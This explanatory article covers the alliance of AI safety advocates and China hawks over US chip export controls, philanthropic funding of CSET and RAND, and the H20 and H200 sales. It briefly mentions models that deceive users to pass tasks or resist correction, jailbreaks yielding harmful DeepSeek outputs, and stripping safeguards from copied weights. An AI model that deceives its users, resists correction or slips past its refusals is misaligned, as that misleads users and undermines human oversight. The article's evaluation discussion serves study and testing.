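# Alliances between AI safety advocates and China hawks

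## The two camps and the measures they share

Since about 2019, AI safety advocates and China hawks have backed many of the same American policies on artificial intelligence for different reasons. AI safety advocates work in policy mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. China hawks see China's government as the chief threat to US security and want to restrict its access to technology. When the Trump administration decided in July 2025 to let the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, people from both groups signed a letter of protest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI safety group, published the letter, and its president signed it alongside a former deputy national security adviser and analysts from hawkish think tanks.

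### AI safety advocates

The best-known statement of what AI safety advocates fear is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which AI researchers and public figures signed. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Advocates worry that developers will build systems more capable than people without knowing how to give them the intended goals (the alignment problem), and that such a system could then resist correction. They also worry about misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. Complaints about bias or copyright are usually called "AI ethics" instead, a distinction that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also draws.

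Three advocacy groups appear repeatedly in Washington. Encode, a small team led by its founder, Sneha Revanur, warns that AI could "enable bioweapons" or "entirely escape human control", and it helped pass state laws on frontier AI companies in California, New York and Illinois. Former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $3 million grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The group works on AI scams and chatbots for minors as well as catastrophic risks, and its ten principles include "maintaining America's lead". The third is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a nonprofit of a type that US tax law allows to lobby.

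Not everyone who worries about AI catastrophe wants to keep chips from China. On the forum of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many safety advocates came, the user alesziegler wrote that the arguments against loosening the chip controls "just don't make sense". Another forum post, *Careless talk on US China AI competition*, criticized a safety newsletter for coming close to a "dangerously simplified" picture of the two countries' rivalry.

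### China hawks

The hawks' case is older than the current AI boom. *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz 2024) traces it to the theft of American companies' intellectual property, China's conduct in the South China Sea, its oppression of the Uyghurs, and years of Chinese espionage, including a successful cyberattack on the US government's personnel office. House Republicans formed a China Task Force in May 2020. The technology section of its September report was mostly about Chinese 5G equipment, with less on AI. In January 2023 the House set up its Select Committee on China, which has become the hawks' main base in Congress.

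John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected to the H20 sales in the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) because he expected the Chinese Communist Party to train models that would "power its military, censor its people, and undercut American innovation". Democrats make the same case. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of China's "surveillance state" in Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), and Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) compared the H20 sales to President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. The camp also has expertise from former security officials such as Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's first White House. In the Senate, Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the main bill on chip tracking, and Jim Banks of Indiana wants chipmakers to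 serve American buyers first. Anne Lord of the Vandenberg Coalition, writing for "proud China hawks", refers to an "existential threat" from China, using the same adjective that safety advocates use for the threat from AI.

Hawks also disagree, chiefly over how much to sell and to whom. Moolenaar would allow chips slightly better than those China can make for itself, so that Chinese firms do not take the whole market. Lord treats the trade itself as a mistake. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) describes how, by October 2024, hawks were also arguing over the United Arab Emirates. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales as a way to hold China back. He said the US should sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", in remarks quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's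 chip sales to China* (2025).

### Chips, weights, evaluations and licences

Developers train an advanced AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. This takes many thousands of AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, takes more chips. Very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC buys its most advanced machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Chips are also physical goods that a government can count, unlike data and research ideas, which cross borders in seconds.

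The CSIS think-tank report *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* calls computing power "almost certainly the largest single advantage" the United States has over China in AI. It quotes a vice-president at the cloud business of the Chinese technology company Tencent, who in May 2025 called the shortage of chips and computing resources the "most severe problem".

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. A rival can also get some of a model's abilities without copying the weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

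A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or see whether it deceives its user when being honest would mean failing the task. They also try jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The US government's testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. When CAISI used a standard jailbreak on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528, the model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models.

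An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on AI chips. The bureau lists controlled items by their technical features, and an exporter has to check the product, destination, buyer and intended use against the rules. If the rules require a licence, the company applies for one, and officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The Biden administration set its main threshold at 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers (600 × 8). TPP doesn't account for memory speed, which matters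 a great deal for inference.

Officials can also impose a licence requirement on a product just by informing the company that makes it. They imposed one on the H20 in April 2025, out of concern that the chips would power Chinese supercomputers, and announced in July that they would lift it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). Neither camp can rely much on a control that officials can create and remove this quickly, which is one reason both have turned to Congress. Krishnamoorthi told Semafor that he wanted a law so that policy would stop "bouncing back and forth" between administrations.

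The licensing power covers hardware, software, source code and technical data that is not public. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that the Biden administration proposed in January 2025 to extend the power to model weights. In June 2026 the White House used it against Anthropic over a model that customers access through the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* treats this use as new because the rules developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another.

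### Four shared measures

| Measure | Safety motive | Hawk motive |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Fewer actors able to build the most dangerous systems; perhaps more time for safety work | Less computing power for China's military and surveillance; a lasting US lead |
| Chip tracking | Knowledge of where large-scale AI development can happen, which any future limit on it would need | An end to smuggling into China |
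| Protection of model weights | No copies of powerful models in the hands of people who would strip out the safeguards | No free transfer of American research to Beijing |
| Evaluation capacity in government | Warning of dangerous abilities or uncontrolled behaviour before release | Knowledge of cyber and biological threats, and of what Chinese models can do |

Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog essay, lays out the usual safety argument for chip controls: existential risk grows as advanced AI spreads, and export controls slow the spread, so they reduce the risk. The essay accepts this argument but adds that it doesn't address who gets to "hold the keys", on which Americans and Chinese are unlikely to agree. Having fewer developers also helps less against loss of control than against misuse, because an American company can lose control of a model too.

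The camps' stated demands are closest on chip tracking. Within six months of becoming law, Cotton's bill of May 2025 would require location verification, a technical or physical check that an exported chip is in the country where it is supposed to be (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further in its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, which include a registry of cutting-edge chips and "geofencing", hardware that makes a chip unusable in an unauthorised country.

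On securing model weights, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) promoted the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, while Carson argued on television that the leading AI companies should harden their security against foreign threats. Hawks come to the subject through cases of copying. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee's investigators judged it "highly likely" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. On evaluations, the two camps agree that the government lacks expertise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that technical knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, which lack the government's knowledge of national security.

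### Agreement, reframing and coincidence

When a safety group and a hawkish senator support the same bill, their relationship could take at least three forms. People on all sides of the debate tend to conflate them.

Some people sincerely hold both views and don't need one camp's arguments reframed in the other's terms. The Silicon Ranch essay takes a position "in the middle", expressing hope that chip controls will reduce existential risk and also hinder mass surveillance by authoritarian governments. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI, included export controls in an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

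In tactical reframing, advocates want a measure for one reason and argue for it with another, usually by presenting a safety measure as a matter of national security. The Center for AI Safety is known for a statement about extinction, but its Action Fund describes its purpose as policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and guard against national security threats. When the Action Fund endorsed Cotton's approach to chip tracking, it cited smuggling, Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, and did not mention loss of control. Something similar happened with government testing in March 2025, when technology groups wrote to Lutnick to defend the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. They accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" (i2Coalition, *Letter to Secretary Lutnick*, 2025). FedScoop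 listed Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, another safety group, among the signatories, alongside industry associations.

Still, making a security argument is weak evidence of a hidden motive. Chris MacKenzie, the spokesman for Carson's group, points out in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* that Carson is a former acting under secretary of defence. Carson may well believe what he says about China's army. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies, too, use the contest with China to seek what they want, including military partnerships and lighter regulation.

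Finally, two groups can want the same thing without talking to each other. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI and China policy, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on what the chip controls were for. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support while its goals stayed vague. This kind of overlap complicates Nvidia's charge against its opponents. The news article *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reports that the company blamed "A.I. doomers" for a Republican proposal on chip sales. Banks, who introduced it, called it an "America First amendment". Shared support for the proposal does not show who persuaded whom, which would take evidence of joint drafting, shared staff or money.

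### Three criticisms

The most common objection is that the alliance worsens race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to develop AI faster and with less care because each fears the other will get ahead. Many safety advocates share this concern. Telling Congress that China must not win gives people an argument for moving faster at home, and opponents of safety rules already use it. Transformer quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI." Defenders of the alliance answer that an American lead allows time to make the technology safe.

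Critics also say the alliance spoils cooperation with China. Zilan Qian has argued that Americans who call export controls "AI safety" damage the cause of safety in China, because China has little reason to take advice from people who have just cut off its access to chips. The Silicon Ranch essay, written in reply, accepts that there is some harm but argues that export controls and cooperation can coexist, because different organisations usually work on them. Beijing publicly opposes the controls themselves. After reports in July 2026 that senators would fold three chip bills into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that always passes, a Chinese embassy spokesman told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

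The remaining criticism is that hawks may decide which measures advance and in what form, because they hold committee chairs and Senate seats while safety groups mostly give briefings. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* portrays the 2022 chip controls as the defensive half of a strategy that also aimed to help American companies build more powerful AI. Kuntz found that for almost everyone in American policy the risk of losing to China "appears to outweigh any other possible risk". If so, a shared bill is likely to keep the clauses that hurt China and lose the ones that only safety advocates care about.

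## The 2022 chip controls and the think tanks funded to reduce AI risk

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and it planned to refuse most applications. Safety advocates and China hawks have both defended these controls since. Critics accuse the safety movement of buying the controls, because several technology officials in the Biden White House came from a think tank that a donor worried about AI catastrophe had paid to set up. The money is easy to trace because the donor publishes its grants, but its effect on the rule is much harder to establish.

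### Chinese computing as a security problem

The Commerce Department was restricting Chinese computing years before that think tank existed. In February 2015 it put four Chinese organisations on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods, because it believed China was using their supercomputers for work on nuclear explosives. It added five more in June 2019 and seven in April 2021 over their military ties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule.

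In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Pentagon opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The commission later recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. China had by then announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which American officials still cited when they explained the 2022 controls.

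Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff had a different worry. They agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who argued in the report *Technology Roulette* that security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A country that is ahead can still have an accident, or get caught in a chain reaction between rivals like the one that led to the First World War.

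### The grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. According to the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's staff expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent and thought badly advised officials could do a lot of damage. The risks they had in mind included accidents, arms races and first strikes by a country afraid of losing its weapons. They wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse".

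The staff also worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. They thought a lot depended on its director, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Five months later, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET.

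The founding team came mostly from national security. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent time in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

Other grants went to two older think tanks, RAND and CNAS, and to a fellowship that pays for technology specialists to work in government and at think tanks. Much of the money passed through Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, whose grant pages include *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The date and amount of one RAND grant come from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network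 of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | AI and security projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
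| Technology Policy Fellowship | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | Fellows in AI and biosecurity policy | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy, over three years | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity | Politico |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Several, including a China studies centre | Good Ventures |
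| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Several, including the same centre | Good Ventures |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8,324,325 | AI policy, over three years | Good Ventures |

The three CSET grants total $101.9 million, slightly more than the $97 million reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's other donors included the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The grant pages for RAND are incomplete. Tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 alone.

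Any argument that philanthropy caused the October 2022 chip controls has to be about CSET, which had received more than nine-tenths of the roughly $110 million given to these organisations and fellows before then. RAND's grants began six months after the controls, so they cannot have helped bring them about.

### From CSET to the White House

Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's cybersecurity project, to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it monthly, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy bore the cost.

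Saif Khan also moved from CSET into government. At CSET he had published several papers calling for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he made the case to the Senate in March 2021. The next month he became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. His co-author Carrick Flynn had written a CSET brief on export controls for AI in February 2020, and Matheny had urged the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment.

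The fellowship grew into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records about $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. By October of that year, Politico had found Horizon fellows in the offices of four senators active on AI, on two congressional committees, and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

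People also moved from government to think tanks. Matheny became RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, joined him. RAND has since become a centre of research on AI security and has published a widely read report on protecting model weights.

### What the controls restricted

In late August 2022, officials told Nvidia and its rival AMD that they would need a licence to export certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. The October rule applied to every exporter. It covered any chip that had both a total processing performance of 4,800 or more and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because chips that train a model together have to keep passing results to one another.

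Officials would refuse licences by default, except for some customers in China with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. The rule also covered chips that companies in other countries made with American technology. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, this included all high-end chips, since they all have some American connection.

The other half of the rule required suppliers to get a licence before equipping a factory in China that made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds as 14 or 16 nanometres or finer for processors with three-dimensional transistors, 18 nanometres or finer for DRAM memory, and 128 layers or more for flash memory. Officials would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default and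 decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. Americans also needed a licence to help develop or produce such chips in China, even if the equipment came from another country.

The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a chip that fell short of one could be sold without a licence. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 without reducing the chip's computing power, and legally sold the new version in China as the A800.

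The bureau published its fix on 25 October 2023 (Visual Compliance, 2023). It dropped the connection test, so any chip scoring at least 4,800 needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data. It also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92, which made it harder to get the same computing power by combining smaller chips. The update extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operated, because a Chinese firm could otherwise have bought chips through a foreign subsidiary. A companion rule revised the controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

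### The reasons officials gave

Three weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the thinking behind it. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that for foundational technologies such as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". As proof that export controls could weaken an adversary over time, he pointed to the sanctions on Russia earlier that year, which had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. His colleague Tarun Chhabra discussed the strategy at Brookings (2022) on 30 September. Commerce officials quoted Sullivan's phrase when they briefed the public on the new rules in October, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Kevin Wolf,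 who had run export controls at Commerce under President Obama, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to speed up battlefield decisions. It also said China was using the technology to watch its citizens. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export rules, made the same points when she announced the rule. The justification did not include accidents, loss of control or arms races, which had been Open Philanthropy's reasons for founding CSET. Sullivan's goal was close to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would talk officials out of.

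### Three sets of accusers

Politico's October 2023 investigation, by Brendan Bordelon, was about domestic AI regulation. The critics he quoted complained that Open Philanthropy's network was steering Congress toward science-fiction dangers and away from bias, misinformation and copyright. Some feared that the network would also help bring in a licensing system that only the biggest AI companies could afford. They had reason to ask about conflicts of interest, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. A watchdog group's director said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy stake.

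Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that his organisation doesn't choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 is hard to reconcile with the first claim, since it invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, although it also asked for ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Fortune (2023) described an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, because the grants are listed on a public website and Horizon publishes its fellows' names, though few people on Capitol Hill may have known who paid a colleague's salary.

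In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz noted in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony. The letter is partisan and mostly about censorship, and in it Cruz calls Matheny a current trustee of Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported that he stepped down at the end of 2023. But RAND admitted helping with the order and described its part as initial recommendations. There is therefore direct evidence that a think tank with Open Philanthropy money supplied text for the executive order.

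In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in February 2024, Jacob Davis accused the movement of using its access to the White House to push a hawkish agenda. He wrote that the October 2022 chip rule gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. He had first made this case in May 2023, citing Matheny's and Khan's careers, CSET's papers and the wording of the rule, which he thought could have come from one of those papers.

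Accelerationists, who want AI to develop fast with few restrictions, suspect AI safety advocates of using national security as a cover for slowing AI. The newsletter From the New World claimed during the 2024 fight over a California safety bill that effective altruists had begun to present their case for slowing AI "in the language of counterterrorism or national security". As evidence it quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, complaining that people at other safety organisations privately agree with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". The complaint is evidence from inside the movement that some advocates tone down their real view, but it doesn't concern China or chips. Nvidia's attack on "doomers" draws on the same suspicion. This suspicion doesn't fit easily with Davis's, since people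 who only talk about China as a cover for slowing AI are not the committed hawks he describes.

### Did the money cause the controls?

Nobody disputes the grants, the jobs or the CSET papers. CSET's founding director and one of its main writers on chips both took White House technology and security posts. The Washington Examiner also cites Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's effort to restrict chip exports. That effort continued until January 2025, so it is unclear from the description what he did on the first rule. Buchanan says that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that he has always worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The Examiner concedes that donors often pick people who already agree with them, and that a shared background does not mean the funder gave orders.

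Davis's other evidence is weaker. The wording he found suspicious, about supercomputers and weapons of mass destruction, follows the grounds on which Commerce had listed Chinese organisations in 2015, four years before CSET opened. Matheny had asked for multilateral controls, but the United States consulted allies and then acted alone. Davis also has no equivalent of the RAND drafts, in which a think tank's own text went to the people writing the policy.

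Security officials had their own reasons and experience. Mark Beall, who helped set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told VentureBeat that national security officials had taken up AI well before any "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. He said anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Wolf had spent seven years running export controls before he joined CSET in February 2022. These officials were not completely independent, since Matheny sat on the national commission that recommended staying two generations ahead. But he was one of many commissioners, and Sullivan could see without a think tank's help that sanctions were hurting Russia.

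CSET probably influenced the contents of the controls more than the decision to impose them. By 2022, an administration that wanted to hold back China's military would very likely have restricted supercomputing in some form. But deciding to target chips and chipmaking machines, and knowing which machines China could not replace, required the kind of detailed research that Khan and his colleagues had been publishing since 2019. In an online discussion, one effective altruist rejected most of Davis's article, including his claim that the controls had wrecked supply chains, but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor.

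### What CSET wanted

Much of CSET's early work on China argued that Washington was overestimating Chinese AI, which counts against the charge that CSET was hawkish. In December 2019, for example, its researchers Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated that China's government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research, when American officials were quoting figures in the tens of billions. At the same time, CSET was studying how to use export controls against China. In *Emily Weinstein's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Weinstein, a research fellow, described her work as finding out how to use such controls most effectively, and said that a country had to protect its technology as well as promote it.

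Effective altruists who were close to these events disagree about how the two kinds of work fit together. In an online exchange in late 2024, one said he had heard that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been quite hawkish for years. He thought there was a 50% chance this was true, and asked Matheny and others to state their views. Another remembered CSET as a calming influence. He said its staff had corrected inflated claims about China because they thought false fears in the security agencies were making an arms race more likely. He was less sure about the export controls, which some of the same people had supported. As he understood it, they favoured the controls partly because these slowed China without doing much to speed up the United States.

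The first man was not persuaded. He saw the controls as a central example of hawkishness, and everything he had read in their favour was about beating China. He suspected that people picked up these views in Washington, where it is damaging to say both that AI will be very powerful and that there is no hurry to build it before China does. Someone else recalled that "we need to beat China" had been a mainstream opinion across the movement until about November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If that is right, many of the safety advocates who supported the controls that October already agreed with the hawks and had no need to disguise anything.

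## The fight over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

In February 2025 five advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in support of Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. According to Axios, they were Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Center for AI Policy, the Institute for Progress (a think tank on innovation policy) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from technology. They praised Lutnick's support for export controls and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on standards. They also praised his support for American chip factories, energy projects and data centres, which would speed up American AI and are harder to explain as safety measures. Trump had already cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, so a commerce secretary who favoured export controls may have looked like the best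 they could get.

By the end of July, Lutnick was defending AI chip sales to China, and the president of one of these groups was writing to him to object.

### The April restriction

On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed to other chips, or a combination of the two. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not use memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, as a criterion.

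In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had outstanding orders for more than 1.3 million of the chips, worth over $16 billion. The think tank also thought Tencent had very likely broken an existing rule on supercomputers by training a large model in a facility with H20s.

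AI safety advocates and China hawks both wanted the H20 restricted. Citing the same $16 billion of orders, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to restrict the chip, and added that this would give the administration leverage in its trade war with China. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw no reason to sell such technology "to a country dead set on outpacing the U.S. on AI development". The House Select Committee on China's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek described the H20 as instrumental in producing the company's reasoning model, R1, and the committee later pointed out that the ban came soon after this report. Officials mentioned only the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, so it is unclear whether either group changed anyone's mind.

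### Comparing the H20, H100 and H200

The export rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP). According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H100, a more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell to China, performs 1,979 trillion, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (Nvidia often advertises double that speed by counting a shortcut that skips zeros, but the export rules ignore the shortcut.) The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because both contain the same processor, as the Institute for Progress explains. The H200's memory is larger and faster.

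| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ 814 mm²) | 2.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, which kept it well below the October 2023 export limits of 4,800 for total processing performance and 5.92 for performance density. But its memory is faster than the H100's.

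Fast memory matters most when a model is answering a user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory and do about two operations per weight. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and only about half a millisecond to do the 140 billion operations, so its processor is idle nearly all the time. An H100 can calculate 6.7 times as fast as an H20 but needs 20.9 milliseconds to read the same weights, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second, compared with 57 for the H20 and 69 for an H200. The H20's lead over the H100 is about 20 percent, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives the same figure for its peak speed.

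During training, however, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. The processor then becomes the bottleneck, and it takes almost seven H20s to do the work of one H100.

The H20 also loses its advantage in inference when it serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all their requests too. In this example, processing speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous tokens on an H20 and about 295 on an H100. Long conversations make memory matter more again, because the chip has to reread stored intermediate results for each user. So the H20 is better than the H100 for some inference and much worse for the rest. It could still help a company build advanced models, because developers now use inference to improve reasoning models, partly by having them write huge numbers of practice answers.

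### The July reversal and the letter to Lutnick

In mid-July US officials said they would let Nvidia sell the H20 again as part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the decision to personal lobbying of Trump by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip" and said the United States was not selling China its best products.

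Twenty people signed the letter of protest that Americans for Responsible Innovation published on 28 July, with Carson's name at the top. They included Matt Pottinger; David Feith, a former National Security Council official and deputy assistant secretary of state; and Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants more American manufacturing. Others came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Hudson Institute, where many hawks work. Tim Fist signed for the Institute for Progress, which had endorsed Lutnick in February.

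The signatories disputed Sacks's description of the chip. They claimed, too broadly, that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, and predicted that China's next generation of advanced AI would depend on it. They expected the Chinese army to use both the chips and the resulting models, since Beijing's Military-Civil Fusion policy requires civilian technology to serve military purposes. They also warned that the reversal would confuse allies and encourage China, or any of the 24 other countries that needed a licence for such chips, to ask for more.

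Finally, they argued that every H20 made for China used up resources that could have gone into chips for American developers. Nvidia had reportedly sold out of its newest chips, the Blackwell line, until the last quarter of 2025, and the H20 uses many of the same components and factories. Senator Jim Banks soon turned this complaint into a bill that would make chipmakers serve American buyers first.

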